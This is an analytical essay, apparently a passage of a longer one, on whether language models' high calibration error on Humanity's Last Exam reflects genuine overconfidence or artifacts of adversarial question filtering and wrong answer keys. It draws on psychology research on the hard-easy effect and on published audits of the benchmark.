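Before submitting a question to HLE, contributors had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no images. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

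Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees graded these questions and helped the contributors improve them. Organisers and expert reviewers then chose the final set. The 2,500 public questions are about a fifth of the 13,000.

Contributors had good reasons to look for questions that models fail. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by altering the number of answer options. Some of the 70,000 attempts are therefore probably revisions of earlier ones.

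Phan and colleagues say that HLE's low scores are "partially by design". The models used to filter the questions still get some right, because Phan and colleagues didn't run them again and drop the questions they got right the second time. Those right answers are one reason they are cautious about scores near zero. Filtering also affects the calibration error, because removing the questions a model gets right lowers its accuracy without changing the confidence it states on the rest.

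### A calibrated model judged only on its mistakes

Suppose a calibrated model answers 10,000 questions. It states 95% confidence on 8,000 of them and 20% on the other 2,000.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8,000 | 7,600 | 400 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 |
| All | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Suppose a model answers 8,000 questions with 95% confidence and 2,000 with 20% confidence, and gets 95% of the first group and 20% of the second right. Its accuracy is 80% and its calibration error is zero. If someone builds a benchmark from its 2,000 mistakes and the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, its accuracy is 0%. Its mean confidence is (400 × 95 + 1,600 × 20) / 2,000 = 35%, and its RMS calibration error is √(0.2 × 95² + 0.8 × 20²) = √2,125, or about 46 percentage points, all of which come from the selection.

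There is a limit to this effect. On all of its own mistakes, a calibrated model's mean confidence can't be higher than its accuracy on the questions they came from. To prove this, write c for the stated confidence on a question. A calibrated model gets a share 1 − c of such questions wrong, so its mean confidence on its mistakes is:

M = (average of c × (1 − c)) / (average of 1 − c)

The averages run over the whole pool of questions. Because the model is calibrated, the average of c is its accuracy A. The average of c² is A² + V, where V is the variance of its confidence across the pool. Therefore:

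M = (A − A² − V) / (1 − A) = A − V / (1 − A)

V can't be negative, so M can't exceed A. In the example, V is 0.09, so M is 0.8 − 0.09 / 0.2 = 0.35, as before. When A is at least 50%, the RMS error on the mistakes can't exceed A either.

The formula also shows which models the filter affects most. The table compares four invented models, all calibrated and 80% accurate on the pool.

| Stated confidence in the pool | Mean confidence on its mistakes | RMS error on its mistakes |
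|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 80% | 80 |
| 85% on half, 75% on half | 79% | 79 |
| 95% on 8,000, 20% on 2,000 | 35% | 46 |
| 100% on 8,000, 0% on 2,000 | 0% | 0 |

Selecting questions that a calibrated model fails makes it look most overconfident when its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The selection has no such effect if the model separates them perfectly, because it already gave its wrong answers 0% confidence.

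All of this assumes that the model repeats its mistakes. Suppose the model in the example fails at random, so that it would get any question it answers with 95% confidence right on 95% of attempts. The filter would still collect 400 of those questions because the model happened to miss them, but on a second attempt the model would get about 380 of them right. It would also get about 320 of the 1,600 others right. Its accuracy on the benchmark would be 35%, the same as its mean confidence, so the filter would not make it look overconfident. On HLE, however, o1 got only 8% right when the evaluators ran it on the final set, so it mostly repeated its earlier failures.

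### How much of HLE's error could the filter explain?

HLE's filter kept only the questions that the other models also got wrong, so it kept only some of o1's mistakes. These could be its most confident ones, so the proof above isn't enough. But counting right answers gives a limit that holds for any subset of mistakes.

A calibrated model that states 93% confidence gets 93 questions right for every 7 it gets wrong. To be calibrated while stating 93% on each of the 13,000 questions that stumped the models, o1 would have needed about 173,000 right answers at that confidence elsewhere in the pool. There were only about 57,000 other attempts. Even if o1 had got all of them right, it would have been right on 57,000 of 70,000 attempts, which corresponds to a confidence of about 81%. If its confidence varied between questions, the limit on its mean confidence on the 13,000 would be lower, because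 the number of right answers needed for each mistake rises faster and faster as confidence approaches 100%.

Selection could therefore explain a mean confidence of up to about 81% on HLE, but o1's was 93%. o1 got 8% of the final set right, and a model can be 100% confident in right answers without being miscalibrated. Accounting for this raises the limit to about 84%, which still leaves about 9 points unexplained.

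The limit is generous to the model, because o1 could have reached it only by stating the same confidence on nearly every attempt and succeeding whenever any of the models did. If o1 had got 60% of all the attempts right, the limit on the stumping questions would be 76%. If it had also been reasonably good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, the figure could be far lower, like the 35% in the example.

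However, the calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The logged attempts are the whole pool.** Contributors may have thrown away many questions before logging anything, perhaps after trying them on a chatbot. If they discarded two for every one they logged, the pool would be 210,000 questions, the stumping ones would be 6% of it, and the limit would be 94%. That would cover all of o1's confidence.
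- **The attempts are comparable.** If many of the 57,000 were easy early drafts, o1's confident successes on them say little about how well its confidence works on finished questions.
- **The reviewers didn't favour questions on which o1 was confident.** They kept about a fifth of the questions, and if these happened to be o1's most confident mistakes, the limit would be about 96%. They had no obvious reason to choose this way, although models may be more confident on clearly written questions, which reviewers prefer.
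- **The answer key is right.** Questions with wrong keys can pass the filter too.

The limit requires no such assumption about the other models' failures. It depends only on how many questions the filter kept, so it would be the same even if GPT-4o and the others tended to fail on exactly the questions where o1 was most confident.

### Did the filtering models look more overconfident?

If the filter inflates calibration error, the models used to filter the questions should have higher calibration error than the models that weren't. The published results include four models of each kind. The table uses only the questions without images because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini can't process images.

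| Model | Used as a filter | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.3 | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.3 | 83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6 | 87 |
| o1 | yes | 7.8 | 84 |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.2 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5 | 73 |
| o3-mini (high) | no | 13.4 | 80 |

The models used to filter the questions have an average calibration error of 85.5, and the others average 81. About 3 points of this 4.5-point gap match the difference in average accuracy, which is 4.8% for the filtering models and 7.9% for the others. Most of the rest is due to DeepSeek-R1. Grok 2 and o3-mini weren't used as filters, but Grok 2 has the highest calibration error in the table, and o3-mini's mean confidence on HLE was 96%, three points above o1's.

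This is weak evidence that the filter doesn't matter, because models tend to fail the same questions. Grok 2 got only 3.2% right on questions that other models had failed, so the filter evidently also removed nearly all the questions Grok 2 could answer. Some of the outside models are also closely related to the filtering models. OpenAI made both o3-mini and o1-mini, and Google made both Gemini models.

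The counting argument also applies to an outside model. If o3-mini had tried the same 70,000 questions and been calibrated on them, its mean confidence on HLE could have been at most about 86%, given that it got 13.4% right. Its actual mean confidence was 10 points higher.

A better comparison would use the questions that the filter rejected. If o1 stated 93% confidence on the 57,000 attempts that didn't stump the models and got about 93% of them right, that would be strong evidence of a selection effect. If it got 60% right, it was overconfident before any filtering. Nobody seems to have published these figures.

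### Psychologists had the same argument about people

People are overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew attention to it in 1977 using two-option general-knowledge questions, where confidence runs from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. People were overconfident on sets where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets.

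Many researchers treated people's overconfidence as a flaw in reasoning, such as recalling evidence for their answer more readily than evidence against it. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed it to the questions instead. In their theory, someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger looks for a clue, such as whether only one of them has a football team in the top division. In West Germany at the time, that clue gave the right answer in 91% of the pairs it applied to, so a person who had learned how reliable it was would be about 91% confident.

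That confidence is accurate for randomly chosen pairs of cities, but quiz writers like questions where the obvious clue misleads. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong. A question comparing Berlin and Rome would be unlikely to appear in a quiz. HLE's contributors had a similar incentive because they could win prizes, and a program told them whether the models had answered their questions incorrectly.

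Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this by giving 80 students 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about which of two cities was larger. The city questions covered every pair from a random sample of 25 large West German cities. On the general-knowledge questions, the students averaged 66.7% confidence and 52.9% accuracy, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. On the city questions, their overconfidence was close to zero. When they said they were certain, they were right 72.4% of the time on the general-knowledge questions and 90.8% of the time on the city questions.

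Griffin and Tversky replied in 1992 that the city questions were easier. Accuracy was 72% on the cities and 53% on the general-knowledge set, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain the difference in overconfidence. They also found overconfidence on questions about American states, though nobody had chosen those questions to be misleading. But accuracy there was between 49% and 68%, the range where the hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence.

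In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) tried to settle the matter by collecting results from many studies with two-option questions. They compared question sets that researchers had drawn at random from a defined domain with sets chosen in any other way.

| | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of question sets | 95 | 35 |
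| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Overconfidence on hard sets matched at 65% accuracy | 10 points | 5 points |

Mean confidence was the same in both groups and only accuracy differed, as one would expect if people judge selected questions by their experience of ordinary ones. The last row is a fairly good reply to Griffin and Tversky, because selected questions still produced twice as much overconfidence as randomly drawn questions of equal difficulty. But the randomly drawn hard questions also produced some overconfidence, so selection doesn't explain all of it.

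### Can statistics alone produce the effect?

Juslin and colleagues argued that much of what remained came from how researchers measure overconfidence. They described several ways the hard-easy effect can appear without any flaw in people's judgment.

The limits of the confidence scale can also distort calibration. Someone who is right on every question can't be overconfident, and someone who is right half the time on a scale that starts at 50% can't be underconfident. Random errors in writing down a percentage push confidence up at the bottom of the scale and down at the top, because answers can't fall outside the scale.

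Accuracy also appears on both sides of the comparison, since it is part of the overconfidence gap. If a set happens to contain a few unusually hard questions, its accuracy falls and its overconfidence rises by the same amount. A plot of overconfidence against accuracy therefore slopes downward even if everyone is calibrated.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu made the best-known statistical argument in 1994, about noisy judgment. Suppose people's beliefs are accurate, but the percentages they write are randomly a little too high or too low. Some of the answers marked 95% will then be ones that people believed were only 85% likely to be right. Fewer than 95% of the answers marked 95% will be right, so people look overconfident at the top of the scale. Noise also weakens the link between confidence and difficulty, so when questions get harder, confidence falls less than accuracy.

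Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own randomly drawn question sets for the scale ends and for the double use of accuracy. Before the correction, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each point that accuracy rose. After it, the drop was 0.20 points, with a margin of error of 0.27, so the remaining effect could be zero.

Keren argued in 1997 that studies had shown overconfidence even with carefully randomised questions, and that there was enough evidence to reject the idea that it was purely a statistical artifact. Juslin and colleagues replied that they could find no study that combined randomly drawn questions, accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence. They proposed a stricter test, that a real bias should show up on easy questions as well as hard ones. Their review covers only two-option general-knowledge questions, so it doesn't settle the issue for other kinds of task.

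Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the exact conditions for the hard-easy effect and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all cases. Overconfidence falls as accuracy rises whenever confidence rises by less than one point for each point of accuracy. Any judge whose confidence responds less than perfectly to difficulty will meet that condition, so we can infer very little about the effect's cause from finding it.

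These arguments apply only partly to HLE. Noise can't explain why o1 averaged 93% confidence, because errors that mostly push confidence towards the top of the scale are a bias. The limits of the scale can't explain it either, since a model that meant to write 8% and was off by 10 points would still write less than 20%.

The stricter test proposed by Juslin and colleagues gives a mixed result for language models. On the easy GSM8k problems, o3 was underconfident, but o1, o3-mini and o4-mini were still overconfident by 2 to 4 points. A few errors in the GSM8k answer key could produce gaps that small.

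### Are language models less sensitive to difficulty than people?

Michael and colleagues found a hard-easy effect in eleven models. Across all the question sets, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct on average. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well. The effect also appeared in questions about age at death, which nobody had selected for being misleading. Michael and colleagues consider noisy judgment the simplest explanation of the effect in people, and they expected models to show the effect for the same reason.

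The effect may be stronger in models. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared three models with the people in a study by Moore and Healy (2008). They used multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level. The expert questions came from GPQA, which was written by people who had or were working towards a PhD. Both sources of questions are older than the three models, so nobody could have used these models to filter them.

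Xu and colleagues found that the models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's did. The table gives estimates of mean confidence, based on the accuracy and ECE they report for the standard prompt, which asks for an answer and a confidence together. It compares high school biology with each model's least accurate expert subject. The last column assumes that the model was overconfident throughout that subject, which is plausible with gaps this large.

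| Model | Accuracy, high school biology (%) | Accuracy, hardest subject (%) | Confidence, high school biology (%) | Confidence, hardest subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 35.0 | 92–98 | 83.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89.7 | 28.9 | 87–92 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.0 | 30.6 | 88–92 | 81.3 |

The models' accuracy fell by about 60 points and their confidence by 3 to 14, so their confidence changed by about 0.05 to 0.24 points for each point of accuracy. In the studies that Juslin and colleagues reviewed, people's confidence changed by about 0.28 points for each point of accuracy on selected questions and 0.47 on random ones. People's confidence scale started at 50%, which left less room for confidence to fall, so the real difference in sensitivity between people and models is probably larger.

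Xu and colleagues also asked the models to answer as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. The models stated higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laypeople, but their accuracy barely changed. Stated confidence evidently depends partly on the role in the prompt.

### Asking before answering

Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked their students how many of the last 50 questions they had got right. On the general-knowledge set, the students were 13.8 points overconfident about individual answers, but they underestimated their total by only about one question on average. *Probabilistic Mental Models* proposes that people draw on different experience for the two judgments, thinking about cities or dates when judging one answer and about how they usually do in quizzes when estimating the total.

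Xu and colleagues tried something similar on models, called answer-free confidence estimation. They asked a model how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, and collected its answers with a separate prompt. On the expert questions, this greatly lowered the ECE.

| Model and expert subject | Standard prompt | Answer, then estimate the total | Estimate the total without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
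| GPT-4o, chemistry | 48.5 | 30.6 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 43.4 | 32.2 | 21.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, chemistry | 51.8 | 52.8 | 21.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, physics | 55.6 | 65.0 | 16.7 |

Asking for a total helped GPT-4o even when it had answered the questions first, but it didn't help Claude. Both models improved when they didn't have to answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the work of answering makes the model fall back on a standard level of confidence, but they say they haven't established the mechanism.

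GPT-4o's average ECE across its nine results fell from 23.2 points with the standard prompt to 13.2 with the new method, a 43% reduction. The paper reports a 58.4% reduction, but that figure seems to belong to Claude 3 Sonnet, because the average printed for each model matches the other model's results.

The method made the models underconfident on some easy questions, and Llama's ECE on college biology rose from 1.4 points to 17.1. It also gives one estimate for ten questions, so it can't show which of the ten answers to trust.

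Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 100 of SimpleQA's short factual questions, where they found the largest contrast. With the standard prompt, it was 87% confident and 31% correct. When it estimated how many it would get right without answering, its confidence was 25% and its accuracy 36%. The paper reports an ECE of 6 for the second result, but ECE can't be smaller than the 11-point gap between confidence and accuracy if the figures cover the same answers. Either way, most of the overconfidence disappeared on the same questions. A model that reports 87% confidence in its answers may therefore have useful information about how hard the questions are that the standard prompt doesn't bring out.

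These results give a rough idea of how overconfident a model would be on HLE without the filter. GPT-4o's confidence on expert chemistry was 83.5% at 35% accuracy. If confidence kept falling at the same slow rate, it would be between 76% and 79% at the 2.7% accuracy GPT-4o scored on HLE, a gap of about 75 points. The published calibration error is 89, about 14 points higher. The difference might come from the filter, but the two studies also used different prompts and different versions of GPT-4o, and the linear extrapolation from 35% accuracy to 2.7% is only a guess.

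## How much of the gap can wrong answer keys explain?

Wrong answer keys probably explain about 10 points of o1's 85-point overconfidence gap on HLE, and at most about 40. A wrong key can cause a confident right answer to be marked wrong, and filtering makes wrong keys more common.

### How a mark can be wrong

A mark can be wrong in four main ways. The two HLE questions below come from *HLE-Verified*.

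- **The key is wrong.** One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose text for the main model to accept or reject. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The key was "less than 1", because different GPU routines give slightly different numbers. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so the judge would have marked the right answer wrong.
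- **The question is ambiguous or has no solution.** A chemistry question about a complex of three proteins and three lipids used incorrect molecular masses, so its equation couldn't be solved.
- **The judge rejects an equivalent answer.** Scale AI notes that a different judge model or prompt could change the result in edge cases, such as how precise a number has to be.
- **A wrong answer matches a wrong key.** A model that made the contributor's mistake and answered "less than 1" would have got the point. A judge can also accept a wrong answer when the key is right.

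Wrong keys, flawed questions and strict judging mostly lower accuracy, and so raise the calibration error of an overconfident model. Accidental matches raise accuracy.

### From true accuracy to published accuracy

Two error rates describe all of these cases. Let T be the true accuracy, meaning the share of answers that are really right. Let s be the share of right answers that the judge marks right, and f the share of wrong answers that it marks right. The published accuracy A is then:

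A = s × T + f × (1 − T)

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use this formula for language models that mark other models' answers. They rearrange it to recover the true accuracy:

T = (A − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a model scores 8% on a benchmark whose marking misses 30% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one. Its true accuracy is 0.08 / 0.7, or 11.4%. If the marking also accepts 2% of wrong answers, the estimate falls to 0.06 / 0.68, or 8.8%. If it accepts 5% of them, the estimate falls to 4.6%. Because nearly all the answers are wrong, even a low rate of false matches has a large effect on the estimate.

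It is hard to measure f precisely enough. If an evaluator checked 200 wrong answers by hand and found that the judge had accepted 2% of them, the margin of error would be about ±2 points, which is most of GPT-4o's 2.7% score on HLE. However, the published score limits f. A is a weighted average of s and f, and any useful judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, so f can't be larger than A. HLE's marking therefore accepted at most 2.7% of GPT-4o's wrong answers.

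Choi and colleagues had eight models mark each other's answers on MMLU-Pro. Most of the judges accepted nearly all the right answers, but several also accepted many wrong ones. Those judges apparently had to work out the answers themselves, whereas HLE's judge receives the reference answer, which makes its task much easier. Nobody seems to have published the HLE judge's error rates.

An audit of the answer key doesn't give s directly either. If 30% of the keys are wrong, s is 0.7 only if the model is right equally often on questions with correct and wrong keys, which is unlikely after filtering.

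### Why filtering collects wrong keys

Suppose contributors write 10,000 questions and 5% of the answer keys are wrong. The models fail 20% of the questions with correct keys and 95% of those with wrong keys.

| Key | Questions written | Questions that models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9,500 | 1,900 |
| Wrong | 500 | 475 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,375 |

A benchmark made from the failures has wrong keys on 475 of its 2,375 questions, or 20%, four times the original share. If a model is right on 80% of everything the contributors wrote, it answers 400 of the 500 wrongly keyed questions correctly, and the judge marks all 400 wrong. Its published score on the benchmark would be 0%, but its true accuracy would be 400 / 2,375, or 17%.

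On HLE, about 19% of the logged attempts stumped the models. If the models failed 95% of the attempts with wrong keys, contributors needed to get the key wrong in only 3% of all attempts for 15% of the surviving questions to have wrong keys, and in 6% for 30% to have them. Neither rate seems high for people writing original questions at the edge of their field.

A contributor who makes a mistake also gets misleading feedback, because the models' disagreement with the answer seems to prove that the question is hard. Expert review should catch some of these mistakes, but Phan and colleagues didn't require reviewers to check a solution completely if that would take more than five minutes.

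Easy questions can survive the filter if their answer keys are wrong, but questions with correct keys have to be difficult. Strong models may therefore answer the wrongly keyed questions correctly more often than the rest.

### How many of HLE's keys are wrong?

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientific research, published the best-known audit in July 2025. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, its researchers checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using independent experts and Crow, an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the keys and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29% and reports that FutureHouse also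 released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

Twenty-nine percent of 321 questions is 93, or 3.7% of the whole benchmark. The audit doesn't establish how many keys are wrong in other subjects. A literature search is much less useful for checking the mathematics questions, HLE's largest group.

Phan and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper. They had auditors solve samples of the questions and estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The rate for those subjects rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if they counted a question as disputed whenever even one reviewer objected. They argue that questions this specialised need several reviewers.

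Their argument has some force. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* states that HLE accepts questions based on unpublished research, so a key can be right even when published papers contradict it. But a disagreement rate isn't an error rate, because experts can disagree with a correct key or agree on a wrong one. By April 2025, three months before FutureHouse published its audit, the organisers had removed errors that people reported through a bug bounty.

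The largest audit is *HLE-Verified*, which researchers at Alibaba released in February 2026. They checked all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. Internal reviewers then weighed the evidence and passed 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the flawed questions, and internal experts chose or combined them to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 were uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the necessary knowledge.

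Not all of the other 73% of HLE's keys are wrong. The Alibaba team passed a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, so a question could fail even if they found no defect. Many of the 1,143 revisions also changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect HLE scores.

The published scores are enough to estimate how many questions had a revision that could affect the results, meaning a changed statement or key. If these questions make up a share k of the benchmark, a model's overall accuracy rises by k times its gain on them. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on these questions and 9.95 points overall, so they make up about 26% of the text-only questions. The scores of four of the other six models give almost exactly the same share.

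This 26% is a rough estimate of the share of unsound questions. It is too high if some of the changes only tidied up notation. Formatting problems accounted for 94.6% of the defects found in the statements of computer science questions, for instance. The estimate is too low if many of the uncertain questions also have wrong keys.

The results by subject suggest that the problem extends beyond biology and chemistry. Of the questions that the Alibaba team didn't pass unchanged, 38.2% in biology and medicine and 36.8% in mathematics had an invalid answer. If the share of questions not passed unchanged was the average, 73%, in each subject, about 28% of the biology and medicine keys and 27% of the mathematics keys would be wrong. The biology figure is close to FutureHouse's. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers mostly couldn't decide.

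*HLE-Verified* cites error reports that other people have posted on Reddit and GitHub. HLE's organisers don't seem to have published a reply to *HLE-Verified* itself.

### The most that wrong keys can explain

Even without knowing which keys are wrong, we can limit how much they matter. Suppose a share r of the questions has wrong keys and the judge makes no errors. A model's truly right answers are either on questions with sound keys or on questions with wrong ones. The judge marks all of the first group right, so they make up at most A of the total. The second group can't be larger than r. Therefore:

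T ≤ A + r

If the judge also rejects correct answers on a share j of the questions, the limit becomes A + r + j.

o1's measured accuracy was 8%, so with r at 30%, its true accuracy is at most 38%. Its mean confidence was 93%, so even with a perfect answer key, both the gap and the calibration error would be at least 55 points.

The best models' scores also give a rough upper limit on r. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61.4% on HLE. A model gets credit on a wrongly keyed question only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key. If this rarely happens, at most about 38.6% of the keys are wrong. The argument is weaker if models have memorised HLE's keys, which are public.

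The table applies the limit to the four models for which Han and colleagues published mean confidence on HLE. It shows the smallest possible gap, in points, if the share of wrong answer keys is 15.4% (HLE's own disagreement rate), 26% (the share of questions that *HLE-Verified* changed), 30% (FutureHouse's rounded figure) or 38.6% (the ceiling from Claude Opus 5.5's score).

| Model | Published gap | r = 15.4% | r = 26% | r = 30% | r = 38.6% |
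|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.0 | 69.6 | 59.0 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 67.2 | 56.6 | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 28.9 | 20.3 |
| o3 | 34.7 | 19.3 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 0 |

Wrong answer keys can't explain most of the gap for o1 or o3-mini unless nearly every plausible estimate of r is too low. They could in principle explain almost all of it for o3, but only if o3 answered nearly every wrongly keyed question correctly, which is implausible for a model that scored 20.3% overall.

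### What happened when the questions were repaired

*HLE-Verified* gives a more realistic estimate because the Alibaba team tested the same models on the original and revised questions. The table shows the results for the full text-only set.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 56 | 49 |
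| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 45 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 55 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 66 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 56 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 73 | 63 |

On average, the repairs raised accuracy by 9 points and cut calibration error from 56 to 47 points, or by about a sixth.

The effect was much larger on the revised questions alone. Claude Opus 4.6's calibration error fell from 59 to 27, about as much as GPT-5.2's. But the Alibaba team had selected those questions because they were flawed, so the results don't carry over to the rest of HLE. The full-set results show how much such questions distort the published figure.

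None of these models has near-zero accuracy. Grok 4.1, the weakest, gained 9 points. If o1 gained as much, its true accuracy would be about 17% and its gap about 76 points. It would probably gain less, because it would solve fewer of the repaired questions than Grok 4.1 did. But some of the 689 uncertain questions probably have wrong keys too, and correcting them would shrink the gap further. A reasonable central guess seems to be that correcting all the wrong keys would shrink o1's gap by about 10 points.

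### How reliable are the repairs?

Models helped the Alibaba team find and fix the errors, which could bias the results in the models' favour. In the second stage, the prompt for one repair model included earlier model responses to the question, and another model chose among the proposed repairs. The Alibaba team treated the models' output as supporting evidence and left the final decision to human experts. But an expert who sees several models agree on an answer may be inclined to accept it, and changing the key to match a mistake the models share would raise all their scores.

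The results show a pattern that this bias would produce. We can work out the accuracy on the unchanged questions from the full-set accuracies and the 26% share. Grok 4.1 got about 24% of the unchanged questions right, but 43% of the repaired ones. GPT-5.2 got about 40% and 52%. Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both, with 48% and 49%.

However, the filter would produce the same pattern even without any bias. An easy question with a wrong key could pass the filter and would be easy again once the key was repaired, while all the genuinely hard questions are in the unchanged group. That group also contains most of the uncertain questions, whose remaining errors would lower its scores. The published figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

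There are two smaller reasons to think the bias isn't large. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained about as much from the repairs as other companies' models did. The Alibaba team also tried to preserve each question's purpose, and moved questions that needed larger changes to the uncertain group.

The search for errors may also have been lopsided. The Alibaba team treated repeated failure by several strong models as a reason to re-examine a question. This is a sensible way to find keys that reject right answers, but it tends to miss wrong keys that the models match. The team acknowledges that agreement between models doesn't prove that a key is correct. If reviewers still corrected more false rejections than false matches, the repaired accuracy would be slightly too high.

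Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3.2's overall gain is 10.79 points in the text but 11.50 in the results table. For Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the figures are 8.92 and 8.20, respectively. The abstract refers to eight models, but the table lists seven. The table also shows identical accuracies for Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking before the repairs, 30.0% on the full set and 14.2% on the revised questions, which looks like a copying error. The mismatches are about one point at most, so they don't affect the estimate that repairs lower the error by about 9 points.

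### Did the models notice the flawed questions?

The Alibaba team also compared the models' confidence before and after repairing errors in the question statements. On the repaired questions, mean confidence rose for every model, by 1.83 to 11.08 points. Over the full set, the change was close to zero because most questions stayed the same.

The team suggests that low confidence could help flag flawed questions. The results are consistent with models detecting missing or contradictory information, but a clearer question might raise confidence even if the original had a valid answer. The team could have tested for this by rewriting some sound questions more clearly and checking whether confidence rose on those too.

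The rise was also small compared with the gain in accuracy. Grok 4.1's accuracy and calibration error on the revised questions add up to about 91 before the repairs and 90 after. When a model is overconfident throughout, this sum is close to its mean confidence, so Grok's confidence hardly changed even though its accuracy rose from 8% to 43%. This is more evidence that stated confidence changes little with difficulty, but it doesn't mean Grok missed obvious flaws in most of these questions, since many were stated correctly and only had a wrong answer key.

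A model isn't given the answer key, so an error in the key can't lower its confidence. *HLE-Verified* claims in its abstract that confidence is strongly associated with errors in the question or the reference answer, but the experiment tested only errors in the question.

### Why false matches mostly harm discrimination

Marking errors can affect calibration error and discrimination very differently. Suppose a model answers 2,500 questions and 50 of its answers are actually right. It states 99% confidence in those and 90% in the other 2,450, so its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how its AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, changes if right answers are marked wrong or wrong answers are marked right.

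| Marking | Published accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 2.0 | 88.2 | 1.00 |
| 49 wrong answers marked right | 4.0 | 86.2 | 0.75 |
| 25 right answers marked wrong | 1.0 | 89.2 | 0.99 |

The 49 false matches are 2% of all the answers, so the ECE changes by only 2 points. But they are half of the answers marked right, so the model looks much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rejected right answers barely change the AUROC, because they add only 25 answers to the 2,450 wrong ones.

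Wrong keys have a larger effect when they reject many right answers. Suppose the model answers 600 questions correctly with 99% confidence in each, but 400 of those questions have wrong keys. Its published accuracy is 8% instead of 24%, which makes its overconfidence gap 16 points too large. Its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.91, which still shows good discrimination.

False matches can lower GPT-4o's ECE by at most 2.7 points, its entire published accuracy. But any of the 67 answers marked correct could be a false match, and if all of them were, its AUROC would contain no information about whether its confidence is higher when it is right. An evaluator could check this with fairly little work by reviewing those 67 answers instead of all 2,500.

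## Which tests would separate genuine overconfidence from these artifacts?

An evaluator testing for genuine overconfidence has to compare a model's stated confidence with its real chance of being right, using questions that weren't selected because the model fails them. The test also needs sound reference answers, multiple attempts at each question and multiple ways of asking for confidence. If the stated confidence is still too high, the model is overconfident. No published study of a benchmark with near-zero accuracy seems to have met all these conditions.

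Each artifact makes a prediction that a test could contradict.

| Rival explanation | What it predicts | Test | Result that would point to genuine overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter kept the model's confident mistakes | The model is calibrated on the questions as written | Ask a random sample of questions from before the filter, and the survivors | A large gap before the filter too |
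| The filter is unfair only to the models that did the filtering | Other models have much smaller gaps | Test models that took no part in the filter | Similar gaps in models that make different mistakes |
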